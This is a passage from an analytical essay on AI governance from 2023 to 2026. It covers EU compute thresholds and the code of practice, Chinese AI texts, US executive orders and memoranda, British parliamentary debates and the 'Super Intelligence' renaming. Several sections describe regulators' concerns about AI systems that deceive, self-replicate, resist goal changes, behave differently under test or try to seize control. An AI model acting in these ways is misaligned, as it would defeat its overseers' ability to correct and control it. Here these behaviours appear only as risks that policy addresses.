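The model's training computation is 3.6 times the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The model is close in size to the largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024. The largest Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, took about 8.4 × 10^23 operations to train. It is a general-purpose model under the Act, but it used less than a tenth of the computation needed for the presumption.

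According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that it will meet it. By the same formula, the 400-billion-parameter model crosses the threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens, a little over a quarter of the way through its training. But companies plan such runs long in advance, so in practice they may have to notify the Commission before training starts.

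A company can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also add a model below the computation threshold, using criteria such as how many people use it or which tools it can operate. This power matters because training computation is an imperfect measure of ability. A developer can train a small model on a larger model's answers and get much of the same skill with far less computation, or improve a model's results by letting it reason longer over each question.

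A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate over time. Better algorithms let dangerous abilities appear below it, as happened with the American threshold, while cheaper chips push more ordinary models above it. The drafters of the code of practice that accompanies the Act had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would face the systemic-risk duties, according to their statement on a Future of Life Institute website. Training a model with 10^25 operations cost tens of millions of euros in 2024, which kept the number of companies small, but the price keeps falling. Under Article 51, the Commission must amend the threshold when it no longer reflects the state of the art. The threshold was still 10^25 in the text in force in late July 2026.

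Even so, an outdated threshold is easier to correct than a failed forecast, because the number is public, the law specifies who must change it, and a company that finds it too low has a reason to complain.

### Loss of control in the recitals and the code

The articles of the Act require companies with systemic-risk models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act lists these risks only in its recitals, the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but recitals create no duties by themselves.

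The European Commission's *Recital 110* lists risks including major accidents, threats to democratic processes, discrimination, models "making copies of themselves" or training other models, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The last phrase comes word for word from the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, and the recital attributes the concern to "international approaches". The declaration was not binding, but its wording entered a binding law within months. This is some of the best evidence that it had a practical effect, and a reason not to dismiss such declarations because courts cannot enforce them.

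The code of practice turned the recital into a procedure. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about a thousand participants, and the final version appeared in July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out the chapter on safety and security. (Yoshua Bengio was also leading the international scientific report commissioned at Bletchley.) CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four risks that a company following the code must always assess:

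- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- offensive cyber operations
- harmful manipulation.

The drafters named possible sources of loss of control, including deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals. A company has to estimate how likely and how severe each risk is and decide whether it is acceptable. If it is not, the company has to reduce the risk and test again.

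The code's weak point is that each company proposes its own criteria for "acceptable" risk, and for loss of control there is no settled science to check those criteria against. Engineers can measure how much a model's advice improves a novice's laboratory protocol, but it is much harder to measure how likely a model is to resist correction, especially if it behaves differently when it detects a test. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, can reject a poor assessment, but it needs experts who can recognise one.

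The code is voluntary. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act, including the duty to assess systemic risks, and must show the Commission by other means that it does.

The Act leaves a more serious gap for anyone worried about loss of control. It applies to models placed on the EU market and exempts research and testing before that point. A company preparing to sell a model must still examine risks that arise during development. But a laboratory in California that trains a powerful model and uses it only there, to speed up its own research, probably falls outside the Act. Some of the people who fear loss of control expect it to begin with this kind of internal use.

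### Enforcement in late 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Companies that had put a model on the market before the duties took effect have until August 2027 to make it comply.

Since 2 August 2026, officials have been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require a company to reduce a risk (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). They can impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could be fined up to 600 million. They can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This is the closest thing in European law to a power to stop a model in an emergency, though it stops sales in the EU rather than training.

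The European Commission's AI Office has held "technical compliance dialogues" with companies since 2025, in which staff and developers discuss how to assess and reduce risks. It calls these its "first tool of choice" and plans to use its formal powers, including fines, where talks fail. This is sensible for a new regulator, because the companies know far more about the models than it does. But the talks are private, so outsiders have little evidence of whether they fix problems or overlook them. Four months after the powers began, companies had shown that they would sign up and report under the Act, but it was still unclear whether officials would take a model off the market against its maker's wishes.

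### Von der Leyen's forecast

The law contains no forecast, but Commission President Ursula von der Leyen made one on 20 May 2025 at a conference on the EU budget. She argued that spending plans needed to be more flexible and used AI as her example. When governments negotiated the current budget, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050 ..." (von der Leyen, 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*).

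So the statement is genuine, and it moves the expected date forward by about 24 years. Both halves need checking.

The first half is a fair summary of what experts thought, though it doesn't seem to be based on any published Commission forecast of 2050. Governments negotiated that budget between 2018 and 2020. In earlier surveys, AI researchers had given even odds of general AI by about 2040 or 2060, though the questions were about something more demanding than "approaching" human reasoning.

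The second half had much less evidence behind it. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, filed a freedom of information request to find its source. *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) reports that the Commission pointed to remarks by three chief executives: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. In November more than 70 scientists signed a letter asking von der Leyen to withdraw the claim and seek impartial evidence. A week later the letter had over 200 signatories, according to *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025).

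In RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, the Commission replied that it was not predicting human-level AI for the following year, only saying that progress had outpaced older forecasts and that plans should allow for several scenarios. This was a retreat from "we expect" and a better argument for a flexible budget, since planning for several scenarios does not require any one of them to be likely.

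The critics were right about the sourcing. An institution that regulates these companies should not base its expectations on their chief executives' views alone, and British officials had warned in 2023 about the commercial motives behind early dates. But executives with a commercial interest can still be right. Judging by METR's results, von der Leyen's sentence, read as a loose prediction that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026, has held up better than the charge that it was hype. Her mistake was to present the prediction as the Commission's expectation when the Commission had not examined it.

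### What the Chinese term means

Chinese officials have used a term for general AI in high-level documents since at least 2017, but it is hard to know how much they mean by it. The most common term is *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), so Wasil and Durgin (2024) started from it when they collected Chinese statements about advanced AI for *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*. *Rengong zhineng* means "artificial intelligence". *Tongyong* means "general" or "for general use", and it is also the "General" in the Chinese name of General Motors.

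Chinese translators use the same phrase, *tongyong* AI, for "artificial general intelligence" and the EU's "general-purpose AI". A Chinese sentence about *tongyong* AI can therefore refer to machines as capable as people or to models that do many different jobs, like the one behind ChatGPT. An English translator has to choose between these meanings, and someone who reads "artificial general intelligence" in the translation may never learn that the other was possible. Context sometimes makes the meaning clear. "General-purpose AI" is usually the safer translation in a sentence about large models and computing centres, but not in one about matching human cognition.

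### The official texts since 2023

The most authoritative statement, and the shortest, came from the Politburo, the group of about two dozen people at the top of the Communist Party. The published summary of its 28 April 2023 meeting on the economy included one sentence that called for attention to the development of *tongyong* AI, for an environment that encourages innovation, and for attention to preventing risks.

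The timing, five months after ChatGPT, supports the modest reading. So do the measures to promote *tongyong* AI that Beijing's city government published in May, most of which concerned computing power, training data and large language models. But the city also wanted researchers to explore other routes to general AI, such as systems modelled on the brain, which makes little sense if the phrase meant only chatbots. The Politburo sentence combines a goal with a danger on either reading. It probably covered both meanings, and the Politburo's members may not have seen any need to separate them.

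Later texts discussed the danger and the ambition separately. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, issued security requirements for generative AI in early 2024. In a passage on long-term risks, quoted by Wasil and Durgin, the committee tells companies to be cautious with any model able "to deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify". This concern is similar to the one in the European recital, and it appeared in a technical standard rather than a speech.

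The Chinese state had so far written its precise rules for AI about speech. Under the same requirements, a company must suspend service to a user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" material, including banned political content, three times in a row or five times in a day. The requirements tell companies only to be careful about deception and self-replication, and set no test or threshold for either.

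The committee went further in its AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024, which described a risk that future AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from people. A second version, in September 2025, added preventing loss of control to its guiding principles and referred to threats to human survival. Both versions are only guidance, but they are more explicit about an AI takeover than the EU's Act is.

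In August 2025 China's State Council published its "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. The plan aims for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. None of its headline targets concerns how intelligent a system should be. In October the Communist Party's Central Committee adopted recommendations for the 2026 to 2030 five-year plan, which the legislature turned into the final plan in March 2026. The recommendations call for carrying out AI Plus in full, leading in industrial applications, and improving laws and ethical rules for AI.

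| Date | Text | What it contains | Goal or danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Politburo summary | One sentence on developing *tongyong* AI and preventing risks | Both |
| Early 2024 | TC260 security requirements | Caution over models that deceive, copy or modify themselves | Danger |
| September 2024 | Safety governance framework | Future AI might try to seize control | Danger |
| August 2025 | AI Plus plan | Targets for the use of AI across society | Neither |
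| September 2025 | Second version of the framework | Preventing loss of control becomes a principle | Danger |
| October 2025 | Party recommendations for the 2026–2030 plan | AI in every industry, with laws and ethical rules | Neither |

### Is China racing to general AI?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the governance of frontier AI, rejects the claim that China is trying to build general AI first, which many American arguments for faster development assume. His *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* contrasts China's strategy of long-term development with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

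The 2025 texts fit this view well. The State Council set targets for adoption, which a country can meet with good, cheap models. A government in a hurry to reach general AI would probably have set a date for it, or at least concentrated money and chips on a few very large training runs. China's 2017 plan did list general AI, but as one research topic among many.

Some evidence suggests that China is serious about pursuing general AI. The Politburo mentioned it by name, and the Party's leaders seldom single out a technology by accident. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence was founded in 2020 with government support. In 2023 its director, Song-Chun Zhu, used his seat on China's top political advisory body to propose that the country pursue general AI as it had once pursued the atomic bomb and the satellite. DeepSeek, the company whose cheap and capable models startled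 American investors in January 2025, describes general AI as its purpose, and the head of Alibaba has spoken of going beyond it to superintelligence. A few weeks after DeepSeek's success, Xi Jinping invited its founder and other business leaders to a televised meeting.

The company evidence is the strongest, because these firms train frontier models and intend to keep doing so. It shows that some people in China are racing, but not that the state has made the race its policy, just as OpenAI's charter does not show what United States policy is. Zhu's proposal is even weaker evidence of a state race, because proposing a crash programme suggests that the state does not already have one.

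A government that wanted to overtake a rival might well publish a plan about factories and hospitals and keep its real plan secret, and reading more published plans cannot exclude that possibility. But a very large training effort needs chips, electricity and engineers in quantities that are difficult to hide, so anyone who claims that China is secretly racing ought to have evidence of some of them. On the published record, Ó hÉigeartaigh has the better case about the government, though "China isn't racing" is too broad if it is meant to include the companies.

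The distinction is also not permanent. A state that has spread AI through its economy and has companies near the frontier could decide to race later, starting from a good position.

### Two ways of avoiding the question

The EU and China both accepted the sentence on "unintended issues of control" at Bletchley, and the EU did so again in its law. They responded very differently to the concern behind it.

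European lawmakers regulated models by the amount of computation used to train them instead of trying to define general AI, as the Americans had in 2023. A company can use simple arithmetic to work out whether its model exceeds the threshold of 10^25 operations. However, the law contains no plan for general AI as such. If a company announced that it had built a system as capable as a person at everything, it would have the same legal duties as for any other model above the threshold.

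China's safety frameworks and its AI Plus plan come from different bodies. Someone who read only the frameworks would think the government was preoccupied with machines seizing power, while someone who read only the plan would think it had hardly considered the possibility. Party leaders can also shift the balance with a sentence in a meeting summary, without amending any law. This lets policy adapt quickly, but it leaves foreign governments with little evidence for judging how much of the caution would survive if general AI looked close.

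## 2024 to mid-2026: Washington and London turn to security and competition

Many American arguments for building AI faster assumed that China was racing towards general AI. From late 2024, that assumption and a broader concern for security and growth increasingly shaped what officials in Washington wrote about advanced AI, and Britain's government moved some way in the same direction. Both governments dropped or postponed binding duties for AI companies and removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. But they kept testing models for several of the dangers they had named at Bletchley in 2023, so it is unclear how much their views had changed.

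### Biden's security memorandum

Three months before leaving office, President Biden sent the security agencies a long set of instructions on AI, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024). In it, he told them that AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose". The passages on developing and testing AI refer to "increasingly general-purpose" models and contain no estimate of when general AI might arrive, much like the executive order of 2023.

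The memorandum was specific about tests. The AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, was to examine at least two frontier models before their release, if companies cooperated. Its staff would measure whether a model could:

- help with offensive cyber operations
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons
- carry out malicious behaviour autonomously
- automate the development and deployment of other models with such abilities.

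The last two abilities matter for loss of control because a system that acts by itself and builds other systems is much harder to stop. The National Security Agency (NSA) would run classified tests for cyberattacks, and the Department of Energy would do the same for nuclear dangers. The institute was to report to the president at least once a year on what the tests had found and whether any fixes had worked. This was a real monitoring system, but companies could decline to take part.

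### A Manhattan Project for general AI

Less than four weeks later, a commission that advises Congress proposed that the government help build general AI as fast as possible. The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" general AI. Congress created the commission in 2000 to study what trade with China means for American security. All twelve members, from both parties, approved the report.

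The commission wanted Congress to authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in a system under the Defense Production Act that requires manufacturers to fill certain government orders first. Biden had used the same act to make companies report on their largest training runs, whereas the commission wanted to use it to speed up those runs.

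The case for such a programme depends on the advantage of being first. *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* (Martina and Tong, 2024) quotes the argument that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can shift the global balance of power. If general AI would shift that balance, and a hostile state might otherwise develop it first, then a slow and careful approach is also dangerous.

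The commission did little to support the second condition. The introduction to its report lists AI among the industries that China subsidises, along with batteries, aviation and robotics, which is evidence of industrial policy rather than of a race to general AI. Announcing an American crash programme would also give China a good reason to begin one. The original Manhattan Project is not a very reassuring precedent either, because the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the first American test.

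The goal was also unclear. The commission defined general AI as systems "as good as or better than" people across all cognitive domains, but added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is a higher standard and close to superintelligence. A programme manager would not know which of the two Congress had funded. Martina and Tong note that the commission gave no specific investment strategies. The document treats general AI purely as a goal, and neither of the actions it spells out for the programme concerns keeping the resulting system under control.

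### Trump's order and the Action Plan

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, ending the duty to report large training runs. Three days later he replaced it with an order of about two pages, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The new order sets a policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and does not address general AI. It required officials to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order and undo any that hindered the new policy. Biden's security memorandum was subject to the same review but formally remained in force for another sixteen months.

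The order also called for an action plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025. Its title begins "Winning the Race", and much of it is about removing regulation, building data centres and exporting American technology. But it also kept a good deal on catastrophic risk. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the copy held in a database of AI laws and policies, warns that the most powerful systems may soon pose "novel national security risks" in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It assigns testing for these risks to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had renamed that June.

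The plan even proposed a mandatory rule for biology. Any institution that takes federal research money would have to buy its synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen both orders and customers, and the government would enforce this rather than rely on voluntary promises.

The plan addresses loss of control less directly. It describes the inner workings of frontier systems as "poorly understood" and proposes a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on interpretability (working out why a model produces what it does), control and robustness. The stated reason is that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence, where lives are at stake. The research could still help with loss of control, but the plan's list of dangers to test for omits autonomous behaviour, which Biden's memorandum had included.

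Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said in *Trump’s surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, that people liked the plan because it recognised that safety and innovation need not conflict. Transformer also observed that the plan "conspicuously avoids" general AI, and one critic it interviewed called the lack of an explicit discussion of loss of control a "missed opportunity".

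That criticism seems right, and the plan has another gap. It encourages companies to publish model weights and leaves the choice to each developer. Its passage on testing makes nobody responsible for acting if CAISI finds, a week before a planned release of weights, that the model could help a novice make a pathogen.

### Congress gives general AI a committee

Congress was more willing than the president to use the term "artificial general intelligence". The defence act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, orders the Pentagon to set up a committee of its most senior officials, chaired by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. An earlier bill, Congress Docket's *S. 2604*, would have called it the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. Negotiators changed the name to the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee", though the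 news site DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) kept the original term in its headline.

AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) requires the committee to write a policy for adopting and governing systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The committee must also forecast which technologies might lead to general AI, assess whether adversaries are pursuing it, and plan how commanders could override an AI system. The Pentagon must send Congress a report by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part.

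This counts as legally binding action on general AI, as both a goal and a danger. Unlike the White House in 2016 and the British government in 2021, Congress also set a date on which the public could ask for the result. But Congress didn't define general AI, so the committee will have to decide what it is planning for.

*The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), notes that the act gives the committee no dedicated staff or money, and that its members might meet only three or four times before the report is due. Busy members may delegate the work to subordinates with less authority. By 30 June 2026, three months after the deadline for setting up the committee, there was no public sign that it existed. The Pentagon had no duty to announce it, so this is weak evidence that it had not been formed. Senator Jim Banks had asked for a briefing in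 March.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's priorities were clearer. In a January 2026 memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, he wrote that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He acknowledged that imperfect alignment carries risks, but the memo contains no estimate of either risk.

### June 2026: cyberattacks and control

By the spring of 2026 the administration wanted early access to the most capable models. Trump signed an order on 2 June, days after abruptly postponing a nearly identical draft for which, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, the White House had already invited AI executives. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets up a procedure with several steps:

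1. Security officials develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations.
2. The director of the NSA decides how well a model must do to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A company can ask whether a model it is developing qualifies.
4. If it does, the company may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
5. The company and the government choose those partners together, so that the people who protect vital systems can find and fix flaws early.

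Every step that involves a company is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. The order does not mention general AI.

Better algorithms would have made Biden's computing threshold less effective, but they do not weaken a test of ability. However, officials can only run such a test once a model exists, whereas Biden's rule required companies to report large training runs in advance. Because the test is secret, outsiders also cannot judge whether its standard is too high.

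The larger change is that the June definition still counts cyberattacks as a danger but drops weapons of mass destruction and the evasion of human control, both of which Biden's order had included. A model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at breaking into computers would not be a covered frontier model.

Three days later, Trump replaced Biden's security memorandum. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the new text as a shift from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing fast adoption, and the memorandum's instructions support that reading. Agencies must quickly bring in the most advanced models from several suppliers, and must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy.

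Yet the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also requires every AI system the security agencies adopt to be "steerable, and controllable". Steerability means being able to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to what researchers call alignment. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Agencies must prioritise research on both. An official worried about loss of control could do quite a lot under these definitions.

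The memorandum is at least as concerned with control over suppliers. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system the armed forces rely on without the government's knowledge and approval. The Pentagon had quarrelled with Anthropic over contract terms that February, and a military has obvious reasons not to want a supplier to be able to shut off its systems in wartime. But the developer may be the first to notice when a model starts to misbehave, and if it has to wait for approval before it steps in, the government may lose some control over the model.

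These requirements apply to AI that the security agencies use themselves. They do not replace the instruction in Biden's memorandum to test companies' frontier models for autonomy before public release. A classified annex was due within 90 days, so the policy may go beyond the public text.

### Paris and a new name

Britain changed its emphasis early in 2025. In January the Labour government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, written by Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped organise the Bletchley summit. The plan aimed to promote growth through fifty commitments on matters such as computing power, data and skills, and the government later said it had met 38 of them within about a year. Testing remained part of the plan, which recommended more support for the AI Safety Institute.

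The Paris summit followed on 10 and 11 February. Bletchley had been an "AI Safety Summit", but France called this one the "AI Action Summit". JD Vance, the American vice president, told delegates that he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the summit's declaration, possibly for different reasons. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. It was therefore probably still concerned about severe risks, though its explanation was also a convenient way to avoid breaking with Washington.

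A few days later, at a security conference in Munich, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, later called the change inexplicable and said it muddled two distinct concepts.

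Security usually means protection against someone who intends harm, while safety also covers accidents, including a system that does damage nobody wanted. Taken literally, the institute's new name would leave out the most feared form of loss of control, in which no person intends harm. The tests the institute went on to run are therefore better evidence of its scope than the name is.

### The Lords ask about superintelligence

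Peers put that question to ministers three times in four weeks. The debate of 8 January 2026, recorded in Hansard (2026), started from a warning by Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service. He had spoken in an annual lecture of "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". Lord Fairfax, a Conservative who prepared his speech with help from the campaign group ControlAI, asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, forbid its development in Britain and seek an international ban.

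Lord Leong, answering for the government, accepted none of the three requests. He said McCallum's warning was about responsibility rather than panic, and that ministers were preparing for the possibility of rapid progress. The institute was running a project to put up to £15 million into alignment research, which aims to keep advanced systems controllable. That is far less than the roughly £500 million for British AI companies that Leong mentioned in the same speech.

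On 26 January, as Hansard records, Lord Hunt quoted the AI Security Institute on a worst case of "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems". Baroness Lloyd, the minister, replied that the government took the institute's research very seriously, and that one focus was tracking abilities that "would test the limits of human control". A week later, according to Hansard (2026), Leong said that the institute tested frontier models against "clear red lines, including autonomous self-replication and deception". The institute therefore still studied loss of control under its new name. Leong did not explain what would happen if a model crossed a red line, and the institute had no power to stop a release.

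Some peers worried about risks other than superintelligence. Baroness Kidron argued that AI would escape control because people had built systems "in which no one is responsible". She also argued that Britain might lose its freedom to act by depending on a few American suppliers, long before any dramatic accident. Baroness Bennett doubted that language models would lead to general AI. Lord Ranger said that most experts expected general AI between 2040 and 2045, if at all.

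Baroness Harding proposed a way to act before the technology arrived. In 1982 the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider research on human embryos. Her committee recommended a limit of 14 days when scientists could keep an embryo alive for only a couple of days, and the limit has lasted about forty years. It is good evidence that legislators need not always wait for the science. But days are easy to count, and there is no comparable measure of how close a system is to superintelligence. Viscount Camrose, the former AI minister, reminded the House that people still did not agree on what general AI meant. Lloyd did not take up the proposal, and said that the institute already worked with other researchers on the wider implications.

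Labour had promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce "binding regulation" for the companies developing the most powerful models. Clement-Jones pointed out to Lloyd that eighteen months after the election, ministers had published neither a bill nor a consultation. Lloyd said only that the government did not speculate about future legislation. Ministers preferred to regulate AI where people use it, through existing regulators. Clement-Jones asked Leong whether this let the developers of general models escape regulation, and Leong answered that the government was still working out at which level to regulate. Leong also reasonably doubted that one bill could cover everything, but Labour had promised something much narrower. Lloyd's answer is the latest firm evidence on the bill, so the bill's status in late 2026 is uncertain.

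### Dropped or renamed?

Over these two years, both governments may have lost interest in catastrophic risk when competition and growth became more pressing, or they may have kept the concern and called it national security, a name that suits sceptical politicians better. Comparing what each government cut with what it kept gives a different answer for each country.

| Policy | End of 2024 | Mid-2026 |
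|---|---|---|
| US duty to report very large training runs | In force | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US tests for cyberattacks | Voluntary | Voluntary, with a classified threshold |
| US tests for biological and chemical weapons | Voluntary, under Biden's memorandum | Voluntary, under the Action Plan |
| US tests of frontier models for dangerous autonomy | Voluntary, under Biden's memorandum | Missing from the Action Plan's list and the June order |
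| British tests for loss of control | Voluntary | Voluntary, at the renamed institute |
| British law on the most powerful models | Promised | No bill or consultation by late January |
| International declarations | Both countries had signed at Bletchley | Both had refused to sign in Paris |

Britain fits the second reading well. It cut very little, because it had never imposed duties on the companies, and its institute kept testing for self-replication and deception. The head of MI5 has even extended "security" to include a threat with no human behind it. It is fair to criticise the government for relying on companies to adopt every safeguard voluntarily, even as it talked about superintelligence more seriously each year.

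The American record is more mixed. The dangers that best kept their place in policy involve a human adversary, such as a hacker or someone making a weapon, which security agencies exist to deal with. Loss of control, which has no such adversary, remained a subject for DARPA's researchers, a condition for the military's own systems and part of the brief of a committee that may not have met. But those safeguards might never apply to a model that its developer uses only in its own laboratory. Under Biden's order, the company would at least have had to tell the government that it was training the model, if the model was large enough.

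The new name has some practical advantages. Security agencies have money, secure computers and staff cleared to study weapons, and a programme that protects the country from hackers is less likely to be the next president's first target. The drawback is less openness. The NSA's threshold and the annex to the June memorandum are classified, so citizens and other governments have to take more on trust than they did when the threshold was a published number.

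## September to December 2026: the United States renames AI "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence", or "SI", the executive branch's name for AI. That day he also signed a safety agreement with executives from six companies. The order is mostly about vocabulary. The agreement deals with several dangers that American policy had covered unevenly since Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, but no law requires the companies to follow it.

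Trump had complained about the name "artificial intelligence" since at least July 2025, when he said at the launch of his Action Plan that the technology was not artificial but "pure genius". Hendrix (2026) reports in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* that Trump floated "supreme intelligence" in December 2025, polled his followers on Truth Social, his social network, on 19 September 2026, and announced "Super Intelligence" to the UN General Assembly three days later. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes in another poll favoured "super" over "superior".

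### What the order requires

The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), Executive Order 14434, requires agencies to use the new terms, as far as the law permits, in official letters, public statements, websites, reports, policy documents and other material that is not a statute. The order adds that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms in any applicable setting.

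The order applies only to new material. The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), lists statutes, existing regulations, earlier presidential actions, contracts, grants and technical documents as unchanged. An agency can therefore comply with the order while publishing a web page about "SI" that links to its own existing regulation on "AI".

The most important clause defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code already calls artificial intelligence. That section comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. According to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, the Act became law on 1 January 2021, almost two years before the release of ChatGPT. The definition covers a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing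 real or virtual environments".

A spam filter meets this definition. People give it the objective of keeping junk out of an inbox. It predicts how likely each message is to be junk and decides which folder to put it in, which changes what the user sees. The statute also describes AI systems as perceiving an environment, building a model from what they perceive and using the model to work out options. A filter that learns from the messages users mark as junk does this too.

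Superintelligence in the usual sense would presumably also meet the order's definition, but the definition does not distinguish it from the filter.

The renaming makes official documents harder to interpret. Anyone who searches them for signs of growing concern about superintelligence will have to discount most of what agencies publish after September 2026. Officials who want to write about machines that surpass people need another term, because "super intelligence" now also covers ordinary software, such as programs that sort mail.

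### Sixty days to write a definition

The borrowed definition may be temporary, because the order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose a definition of "Super Intelligence" for Congress to enact, including possible changes to the statutory definition of AI. He was also to recommend how the executive branch should apply the proposed definition.

The 60 days ended on 28 November. It is unclear whether Kratsios has submitted a proposal, and he could have met the deadline without publishing anything. Eight days later, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), a *Newsweek* article, still explained the term using the borrowed definition, but this is only weak evidence that no replacement exists.

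A new statutory definition could matter more than the renaming. Wiley says related laws might need changes, including the CHIPS and Science Act and the laws authorising AI research at the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. If Kratsios proposed replacing the old definition with one limited to systems that surpass people, those laws might no longer clearly cover ordinary AI. If the new definition were as broad as the old one, only the label would change. A separate, narrower category would avoid both problems. It would also give Congress a legal test for AI beyond human ability, which it left out of the 2026 defence act.

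Wiley expects the proposal to build on Kratsios's 23 September speech to the UN Security Council. He stressed economic growth and scientific discovery, described American work on testing models, and argued against new international governance structures that could constrain innovation. These policy positions give little indication of how capable a system would have to be to count as "Super Intelligence".

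### Is the name accurate?

The White House argues in the order that today's technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when people first used the term "artificial intelligence". John McCarthy used it in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College. The White House says frontier systems do more than imitate parts of human intelligence, because they "amplify human ingenuity" in science, medicine and other fields. According to Stanciuc, it also objects in the accompanying fact sheet that the old name implies the tools merely copy human thinking.

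Some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate, as Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*. METR's results support the White House's claim that the best systems have changed enormously, but that would justify a new name only for frontier systems, and the order renames every system the statute covers. A tool can also amplify human ingenuity without exceeding it, as a microscope does for a biologist, so amplification alone does not make a system superintelligent.

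Under the five treatments, the order is silent on general AI and, despite its title, on superintelligence. The passage about a "new era of Super Intelligence" describes systems already in use, so it doesn't count as an acknowledgement. The one task the order assigns is to define a term, and none of its instructions concerns catastrophic risk or loss of control.

### The accord

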